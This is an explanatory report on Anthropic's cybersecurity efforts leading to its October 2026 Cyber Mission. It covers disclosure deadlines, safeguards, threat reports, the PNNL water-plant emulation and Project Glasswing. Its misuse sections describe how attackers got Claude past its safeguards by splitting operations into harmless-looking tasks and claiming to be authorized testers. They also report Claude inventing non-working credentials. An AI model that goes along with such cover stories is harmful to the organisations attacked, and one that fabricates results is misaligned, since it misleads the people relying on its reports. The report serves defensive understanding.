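# Anthropic's Cyber Mission of October 2026 and the cybersecurity work that led to it

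## What the Cyber Mission is, and the security terms needed to follow it

The Cyber Mission is an effort by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, to support defenders, the people who protect software and industrial systems against attack. It began on October 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) called it "a long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on". It started with two parts. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP) provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect the machinery behind power, water and transport. OSS Scanner uses Claude to scan open-source software, the freely shared code on which most other programs depend. It sends its reports, at no charge and without human review, to the maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code.

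### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water and transport. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), meaning the controllers, control software and networks that operate physical equipment such as pumps and switches. A controller is a small, sturdy computer that reads sensors and drives motors or valves. A break-in at a waterworks can therefore stop the water supply, whereas one at an office usually leads to the loss of data or money.

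OT is also much harder to fix than an office laptop, which can download an update and restart overnight. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that industrial equipment runs for decades and operators often cannot take it offline to install a fix, so known flaws can stay unfixed for years. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists testing and deploying fixes without disrupting a utility among the biggest challenges in the field, and says it is unclear how the companies in the CIDP will do this.

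These systems were too specialized to get the security attention that office computing gets. For a long time their obscurity also gave them some protection, because attacking them took expertise and effort, which deterred many hackers. Specialists interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI is now lowering that barrier while giving defenders new capabilities, though this is their opinion and not a measured effect.

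### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

A hypothetical water utility has forty pumps, each with the same make of controller. The controller's software accepts messages over the plant's network. Every message begins with a number that gives its length, but the software never checks that number. If someone sends a message longer than the number indicates, the extra data spills into neighboring memory, and a carefully built message can plant instructions there. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use.

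Such mistakes are common in real code. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws its models have found lists dozens of memory errors of this general kind. One is in open62541, open-source code that industrial machines use to exchange data.

The flaw is called a zero-day until the manufacturer learns of it, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. An attacker who finds it first can write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here the exploit is a message that stops the pump. Because no fix exists yet, the utility has to rely on general precautions, such as keeping the controllers off the public internet.

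Suppose instead that a security researcher finds it with the help of an AI model. The model's finding is only a candidate until someone triages it, which means checking whether the vulnerability is real and how serious it is. For the pump controller, the researcher would buy the same device, send it the message and see what happens. The flaw rates as high or critical if anyone who can reach the network can stop the pump, and lower if the attacker has to be in the pump house with a cable.

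Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's program for finding flaws in important software, describes how the company triages possible flaws. Its staff or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses the severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainer. Anthropic takes this care because maintainers were already receiving large numbers of low-quality AI-written bug reports, and each false report takes time away from real ones.

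The manufacturer then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here, it might need only a line or two of code to check the length of each message. Anthropic reported that, as of May, high- and critical-severity bugs its models had found in open-source code took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of an estimated 530 such bugs. The average presumably covers only finished patches, so it would leave out the slow ones. The manufacturer may also publish an advisory, often with a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue.

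The utility is still unprotected until it installs the patch on its forty controllers. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, defines the "patch gap" as the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. This gap is dangerous because anyone who compares the old software with the new can see the added length check, which shows them where to attack. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that AI models excel at this kind of mechanical analysis, so the time between a patch and a working exploit is shrinking. Silvanovich, who works at Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days, goes further and says it is now reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to produce an exploit.

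The manufacturer might release its patch on a Monday in November, and an attacker might have an exploit by that evening, but the utility's next planned shutdown might not be until April. The utility would stay vulnerable until all forty of its controllers ran the new software.

### How long a flaw stays private

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a set time. This is the usual compromise between publishing at once, which helps attackers, and telling only the maintainer, who could then put off the repair indefinitely.

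In May Anthropic gave the industry's long-standing convention for disclosing a vulnerability as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. The 45 days give users time to update. The 90 days usually run from the report to the vendor, not from discovery. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts from when the team notifies the vendor, and Anthropic also counts from the report when it determines which of its cases are overdue. The difference matters when triage is slow, because the vendor can't act on a flaw it doesn't know about.

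These periods are now getting shorter. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline in steps. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set new deadlines for flaws the company reports on or after January 1, 2027. The table shows the deadlines in days from the report.

| Policy | Details public if no patch appears | Full details public if a patch appears on day 14 |
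|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before January 1, 2027 | day 90 | about day 59 |
| Anthropic, later reports, high or critical severity | day 30 | day 44 |
| Anthropic, later reports, other severities | day 45 | day 44 |
| Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 | day 90 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | day 60 | day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | day 30 | day 30 |

In the second row, details of a patched flaw come out later than details of an unpatched one, to give users time to install the patch. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days.

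Both organizations give the same main reason for the change. The 90-day window was based on the assumption that a privately reported flaw would stay private because nobody else was likely to find it. Anthropic no longer believes this, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports that such rediscoveries are becoming more frequent but has not published the figures. Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year. If its own searches have sped up that much, attackers' searches probably have too.

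Project Zero no longer adds "soak time" after a patch before publishing technical details, on the grounds that attackers can read the patch anyway and a delay only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has shortened its delay from 45 days to 30. They disagree about how much a full technical write-up helps an attacker who already has the patch. Anthropic also gives minor flaws more time than serious ones, while Project Zero treats all flaws alike because severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw.

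Shorter deadlines carry risks, which vendors raised with Project Zero before it set its schedule. An abrupt cut could expose flaws that nobody has fixed, push vendors to repair whatever has a deadline before something worse that has none, and lead a vendor that cannot meet the date to stop trying. Project Zero is therefore moving to 30 days over more than a year, whereas Anthropic will adopt that deadline for serious flaws on January 1, 2027. As Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic is already holding serious flaws that remain undisclosed after more than 90 days, the old limit, and their maintainers have 30 more days.

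Anthropic allows exceptions to its deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the period is seven days, with a possible seven more. For software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor. The invented pump controller would almost certainly qualify. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

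### Why the same skill serves attack and defense

The person who triaged the pump flaw had to build a message that stops the pump. That message is an exploit, and an attacker could use it to cause harm. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" because the abilities that let a security team find and fix a vulnerability also help an attacker exploit it. A request to find the error in the controller's code and prove that it can be exploited may read the same whether it comes from an engineer at the manufacturer or an intruder.

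Anthropic's main response is safeguards, which are checks that stop a model from answering requests that could help an attack. Many are classifiers, automated filters that sort requests by risk. The safeguards block most cyber work on the Claude models open to everyone. A flagged request is not always refused, however. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answered instead.

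The filters also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so the share must be far higher for someone who looks for vulnerabilities all day. This is why Anthropic also runs the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which gives vetted security professionals access to models that block less of their work.

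A company's safeguards also cover only its own models. In May, Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and warned that releasing them without strong safeguards would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. It believed at the time that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, with filters set to err on the side of blocking.

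### Two security teams and four model families

Two groups inside Anthropic produce most of its published security work. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, tests what the models can do. In security, a red team plays the attacker to expose weaknesses. The team published the November change to the disclosure deadlines and *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the post that introduced OSS Scanner. According to that post, language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

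According to Anthropic's *Security* page, the Threat Intelligence team identifies and disrupts operations in which attackers use Claude. The team's latest report listed there, from September 2026, covers eight months of cases. Both the Threat Intelligence team and the Frontier Red Team report on their own employer's product, but the Frontier Red Team's results concern what an attacker could do with a model, while the Threat Intelligence team's concern what attackers have tried and Anthropic has noticed.

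Four families of Claude models are relevant here. Opus, Sonnet and Fable, which is more capable than either, are available to all customers with the cyber safeguards on. Access to Mythos is restricted. It is the same underlying model as Fable, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

Anthropic never gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the line, a general release. From April 2026 it shared the model with about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in important software. On June 9 Anthropic split the line into two names, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When the Cyber Mission began in October, the current versions were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Version 5.2 of both followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations that want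 Mythos for security work can apply through the CVP.

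## 2025 to March 2026: first reports of misuse and first experiments in defense

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's first threat report of 2025, was published in April and described four cases of misuse. As far as Anthropic could tell, they had done little damage. A commercial propaganda service used Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media accounts and to decide which posts they should like or share. Another user built tools for trying leaked passwords on security cameras, a third polished scam messages aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice wrote malware well beyond their own skill. Anthropic banned the accounts. It had not confirmed that anyone used the password tools, scam messages or malware.

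Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, later said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that attackers in March 2025 were copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. Anthropic then released Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a computer instead of only suggesting them, and attackers began using it too.

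### Extortion and spying, summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware does. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage of the report and says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

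Claude worked on every stage of this. It searched for exposed systems, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files, reviewed the victims' accounts to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given it a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorized security testing. Anthropic gives no percentage for Claude's share of the work. Its descriptions of the case also don't quite match. Klein told The Verge, as relayed by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", while the company wrote in November that humans were still directing the work. Both can be true if Claude carried out each stage and a person decided what came next.

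Anthropic reports few failures in this case. Claude's first methods for hiding malicious programs from antivirus software failed, and it then supplied others. The company does not say whether any victim paid, so outsiders cannot judge how well the extortion worked.

The August report also describes an attack on what Anthropic calls Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Over nine months, an attacker whose methods resembled those of Chinese state-linked groups appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to gather intelligence. It mentions no attempt to reach a controller or interrupt a service, so the attack was on infrastructure companies' data and not, as far as anyone has reported, on their OT.

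This attacker used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst. Anthropic found that the attacker used it for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by purpose. That count doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, because a tactic counts once whether Claude wrote a whole tool for it or answered a question. The attacker was already skilled and had experience with several kinds of system, so Claude may mostly have helped them work faster. Anthropic reports no failures by Claude in this case.

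Anthropic's analysts found both the extortionist and the spy through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they searched activity on the platform without an alert to prompt them. After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began building a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method. After the Vietnamese case, it added monitoring and informed authorities.

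Automated checks had worked better against a North Korean group in October 2024. They banned two of the group's four new accounts before it had entered any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. It was using internet addresses that other researchers had already published, which presumably made it easy to recognize.

### An attack on a model water plant

That same summer, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude to attack a mock water treatment plant. They were practicing adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attacker's behavior, or a particular attack, to improve defenses against it.

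Suppose the hypothetical water utility with the forty pumps receives a report on a break-in at another utility. Its engineers want to know whether their own defenses would have stopped the intruder. To find out, someone has to turn the report into a working sequence of actions, run it against a copy of their systems, and note which actions set off an alarm. The engineers then change the defenses and run the attack again to check whether the change worked.

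The first part is slow. Loc Truong, who leads the project, said in PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that defenders usually get only a text document. Rebuilding the attack from it can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A complex attack may have a hundred steps. Existing software such as Caldera, a free program from the research organization MITRE, automates some of them, but people still have to enter many settings by hand and fix whatever breaks.

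Truong's team built ALOHA, a system that works with Caldera and uses Claude to do most of this. A person describes the attack in plain English, and Claude turns the description into a chain of actions, using tools the researchers prepared in advance. When a step fails, the system tries to fix it. In the test, ALOHA attacked a model plant that combines computers with a physical process, one of several that PNNL runs for the US government's cybersecurity agency. The team used Claude Sonnet 4, which was already out of date by the time Anthropic wrote about the test.

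According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that ALOHA cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from several weeks to three hours. PNNL wrote in its own announcement that *defending* against the attack, which had more than 100 steps, took three hours. Anthropic's wording is more plausible, because PNNL compares the three hours with the weeks it takes to reconstruct an attack.

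Neither organization describes a human team rebuilding the same attack for comparison. The three-hour figure comes from a test, while the estimate of weeks comes from experience of how long such work usually takes. Kristopher Willis, Truong's colleague, gave a second example in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. He said that a few years earlier a person had needed 20 to 30 days to rebuild the methods in a criminal group's leaked manual, and that ALOHA can do it in about an hour. Even if these estimates are several times too high or too low, ALOHA saves a lot of time.

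In one run, a prepared tool failed and Claude switched to another known method that the researchers had not supplied. This helps defenders, because the exercise continues without anyone stepping in, but an attacker's system would recover in the same way. Anthropic expects this resourcefulness to grow as models improve.

A model plant allows tests that no utility would permit on its real one, where a mistake could cut off the water. The researchers can repeat the attack after every change to the defenses and see whether the change stopped it. The results are good evidence about one attack on one set of equipment, but much weaker evidence about other plants, which have different machines. Truong named tests on other types of system as an important next step. The exercise began with a description of the attack, so it measured how fast Claude can rebuild a known attack, not whether it could plan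 one on an unfamiliar plant. Neither Anthropic nor PNNL says whether the emulated attack reached the plant's controllers. No simulation can show whether a small utility has the staff to act on the results, or can shut anything down to install a fix.

Anthropic concluded that neither partner could have done the project alone, because Anthropic had the model and PNNL had the plant and the expertise. Anthropic later divided the work in the CIDP in much the same way.

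### Training a model for defense

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders*, published on October 3, 2025, cited the extortion scheme and the spying on telecommunications as signs that AI had become useful to attackers in practice. The company wrote that it would keep catching such attackers, but it thought the most scalable answer was to build AI for defenders.

Before Sonnet 4.5, Claude's security skills had been a by-product of general improvements. For that model, a small research team worked specifically on improving its ability to find vulnerabilities, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team left out skills that clearly favor attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. This separation can only be partial, because security skills can be used for both attack and defense.

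The results depended heavily on how many attempts the model had, and attackers and defenders alike can pay for more. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced a known flaw in 28.9% of cases with a budget of $2 per flaw. With 30 attempts, at a cost of about $45, it succeeded in 66.7% of programs. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in more than 33% with 30.

Claude did less well at patching. Anthropic had it compare its own patches with ones written by human programmers, and it judged 15% to be equivalent. The true share of good patches may have been higher, since a flaw can often be fixed in more than one way. But a patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working, and Anthropic called patching the harder task.

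When Anthropic published these results, it already knew of a larger attack than the two it cited. It detected that attack in mid-September and disclosed it on November 13.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed this operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. (CyberScoop's article opens with at least 30 breached organizations, but that is the number of targets.)

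The attackers had built a program that split each operation into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in and deciding which data to keep. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic (2025) wrote that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

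The estimate is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It covers only the tactical work, not the construction of the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took a lot of human labor. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. So AI helped the attackers considerably, but they were already able to build such a system. Anthropic also overstated the speed of the attack at first. Its summary originally gave a rate of thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

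Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results, just as maintainers have to check for invented bug reports. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This sounds more like an alarm than the manual searches that uncovered the August cases, but it came too late to prevent several break-ins. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

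### The argument over missing evidence

Security researchers objected mainly to the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's report. Threat reports usually include these traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organizations can search their own records for signs of the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing readers could act on and that it described off-the-shelf techniques that existing products already detect.

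The Stack collected harsher reactions and cited a counterexample from a month earlier, when the security firm Volexity had published indicators in its report on a group it believed was using AI models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. His accusation came from a competitor and concerned Anthropic's motive, so it doesn't bear on whether the attack took place.

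Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but asked for the details that would make the report useful: which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, and where the model had failed. Ordinary automation can do some of the same work, and the 80 to 90% figure does not show how much of the work only an AI model could have done.

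Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and had not wanted to make them public. This addresses the suspicion that Anthropic had no indicators, but it doesn't help organizations without an agreement, and a small water utility is unlikely to have one. Anthropic did include indicators of compromise in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it had found lone criminals working in much the same way as the state group.

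Beaumont and Anthropic largely agree about the tools. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing software and used hardly any custom malware. Beaumont concluded that existing defenses can cope, while Anthropic concluded that many others will soon be able to mount similar attacks. Which conclusion is right for an organization depends on whether it has those defenses. Daniel Card, another security professional whom The Stack quoted, complained that most organizations can't manage decent passwords or patch the servers they know about.

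### February 2026: 500 flaws in open-source code

Unlike the attacks Anthropic had reported, its defensive work searched for previously unknown vulnerabilities. On February 5, 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 of them in open-source software, all of high severity.

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search at Anthropic, gave the model a simulated computer with the latest code of each project and ordinary programming and security tools. They gave it no special instructions. The tools included fuzzers, which feed huge amounts of random input to other software to see what breaks. Some of the projects had been running fuzzers for years, so any remaining flaws were hard to find that way.

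Claude found a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, after fuzzing and a first reading of the code had found nothing. It went through the project's record of past changes, came upon an earlier security fix, and located another place in the code where the same fix was missing. The programmers of CGIF, a library for GIF images, had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is almost always true, but Claude worked out an exception from how the compression method behaves. Carlini and colleagues point out that a test could have run every line of CGIF's code and still missed the flaw. The maintainers have since patched both flaws.

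The researchers concentrated on memory errors, such as the pump controller's missing length check, because these are relatively easy to confirm. If the program crashes, something is wrong. Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, and then human researchers checked every flaw and at first wrote the patches by hand. Claude found flaws faster than they could check them, so Anthropic had to bring in outside researchers to help.

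The 500 figure includes only confirmed flaws, and only the first patches had arrived when the team published it. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many projects they searched or how many candidates turned out to be false, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The figure also provides little information about logic errors, where a program runs normally but lets the wrong person in. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote as if all 500 flaws had gone undetected for decades, but the researchers had said this only of some.

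Some programmers dismissed the announcement as advertising. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted in Willison (2026), replied that researchers he talked to were taking it seriously. He thought vulnerability research might suit language models better than any other work in software engineering, because it depends on recognizing patterns, models can learn from a huge public record of past flaws, and they can quickly test their guesses.

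At the same time, Anthropic added probes to the new model as a safeguard. The probes measure activity inside the model while it produces an answer and can detect signs of particular kinds of misuse. Anthropic said it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and warned that this would interfere with some legitimate research. Carlini and colleagues also doubted that the 90-day disclosure window would remain workable given the number of flaws that models would find. Anthropic announced shorter deadlines nine months later.

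### From research to a product

In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team, described a race between defenders and attackers and said Anthropic wanted to get the tools to defenders as fast as possible. On February 20, fifteen days after the Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security as a limited preview for business customers. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) lists the water plant test and the 500 flaws as part of the research behind the product.

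Claude Code Security follows how data moves through a program and how the program's parts work together. This lets it find flaws that are not on the lists of known bad patterns that most automated scanners use. Claude then tries to disprove each finding, rates its severity, states how confident it is, and suggests a patch. A developer must approve every change.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* reported that threat researchers had told the publication AI tools were best at finding lower-impact bugs, and that many organizations still needed experienced people for the serious ones. The 500 high-severity flaws are evidence against the first claim, but people had checked those flaws, which supports the second. Testers also had to agree to scan only code that their company owned, presumably so that they wouldn't search other people's software for weaknesses.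 This rule excluded open-source projects, but Anthropic was also inviting open-source maintainers to apply for free, faster access, so it would have needed different terms for them.

The preview lasted a little over two months, and hundreds of organizations took part. On April 30, Anthropic renamed the product Claude Security and opened it to all customers on its Enterprise plan, now with the newer Opus 4.7 (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). Customers had asked for regular scans instead of single audits, so Anthropic added scheduling. Customers also cared more about the time from a scan to an installed fix than about the number of findings. CrowdStrike, which would later join the Cyber Mission, was among the security companies building Opus 4.7 into their own products.

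### Finding flaws before exploiting them

The clearest measurement of Claude's abilities in this period came from the Firefox web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 6, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

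Claude found the first flaw in twenty minutes. While three Anthropic researchers confirmed it and filed a report with a suggested patch, Claude produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla's engineers looked at a few more confirmed flaws and then told Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each one first. Anthropic sent 112 reports, about one in five of which turned out to be a vulnerability. Mozilla could handle this because it had staff for the job and had asked for the reports. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. The Firefox work didn't show whether those projects could cope with unreviewed reports, and OSS Scanner would later depend on whether they could.

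Ben Asher and colleagues also tested whether Claude could exploit the flaws it had found. They ran several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and Claude produced working exploits for two of them. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without some of its normal protections, including the one that limits the damage when an attacker gets in. The researchers concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage.

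The advantage was limited to unknown flaws, and it held only if maintainers wrote patches and users installed them before attackers caught up. The intruders in Anthropic's 2025 reports had mostly used stolen passwords and existing tools, and scanning open-source code offers limited protection against those. Of the defensive projects up to March 2026, only the water plant test dealt with an intruder moving through a working system, and it was a single exercise on a model of a plant.

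Ben Asher and colleagues did not expect the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them to last very long, and urged developers to use the time. About a month later, in April, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could match or surpass elite human experts at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

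## April to September 2026: Project Glasswing and the shift from finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and feared that attackers would use these abilities against the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably prevent this, and planned to test new ones on a less risky Opus model first.

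The biggest change since Opus 4.6 was in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 had produced only two exploits for Firefox, both against a weakened test version. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mythos Preview linked four vulnerabilities into a single attack on a web browser. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to contain an intruder, and gained higher privileges on the computer. Anthropic said this would have taken experts weeks.

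Anthropic described three of the model's findings, all patched by then. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. For many flaws that had no patch yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code to check that Anthropic had the finding in April.

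Withholding Mythos Preview could only delay wider access to a model with its security skills. Anthropic attributes those skills to the model's general strength in programming and reasoning, which other developers are also working to improve. In June the company estimated that many others would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Through Project Glasswing, it tried to use the delay by giving Mythos Preview to organizations whose software many others depend on.

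### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Most make software or run services that huge numbers of other organizations use, so one repair can protect many of them at once. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement.

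Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage trial break-ins on their own systems. They were to share with each other as much of what they learned as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after 45.

Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits presumably cost the company less than their face value, because they pay for its own product. Once they run out, partners pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. (A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.) IAPS estimated that the model cost roughly five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. It doubted that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in open-source projects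 that pay little or nothing for reports. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organizations, with $2.5 million going to two security initiatives through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Anthropic later let them share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. Secrecy makes little sense when the same flaw affects organizations outside the program. For example, large US banks with access to the model had rushed to deal with the many flaws it found, and community and regional banks without access needed those findings too.

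### What the UK's tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The simpler tests in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

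Each of those tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

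The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many of the organizations that Glasswing was meant to help indirectly, such as small utilities and hospitals, probably have relatively weak defenses.

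Another simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result gave little evidence of its skill with industrial ones. About a month later, in May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

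The same tests cast doubt on how long the defenders' head start would last. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic listed among publicly available models in June, matched the original Mythos result on The Last Ones within weeks, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months may still have been right for the hardest work, such as building sophisticated exploits, which AISI's simulations don't measure separately.

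### Ten thousand flaws in a month

Anthropic reported on May 22 that, after one month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Most had each found hundreds. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

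With Mythos Preview, Mozilla's staff discovered 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox and repaired them all. Their search of version 148 with the earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned up less than a tenth of that number. Most of the difference probably came from the model, since Mozilla was searching the same program only two versions later, although its staff had also gained practice.

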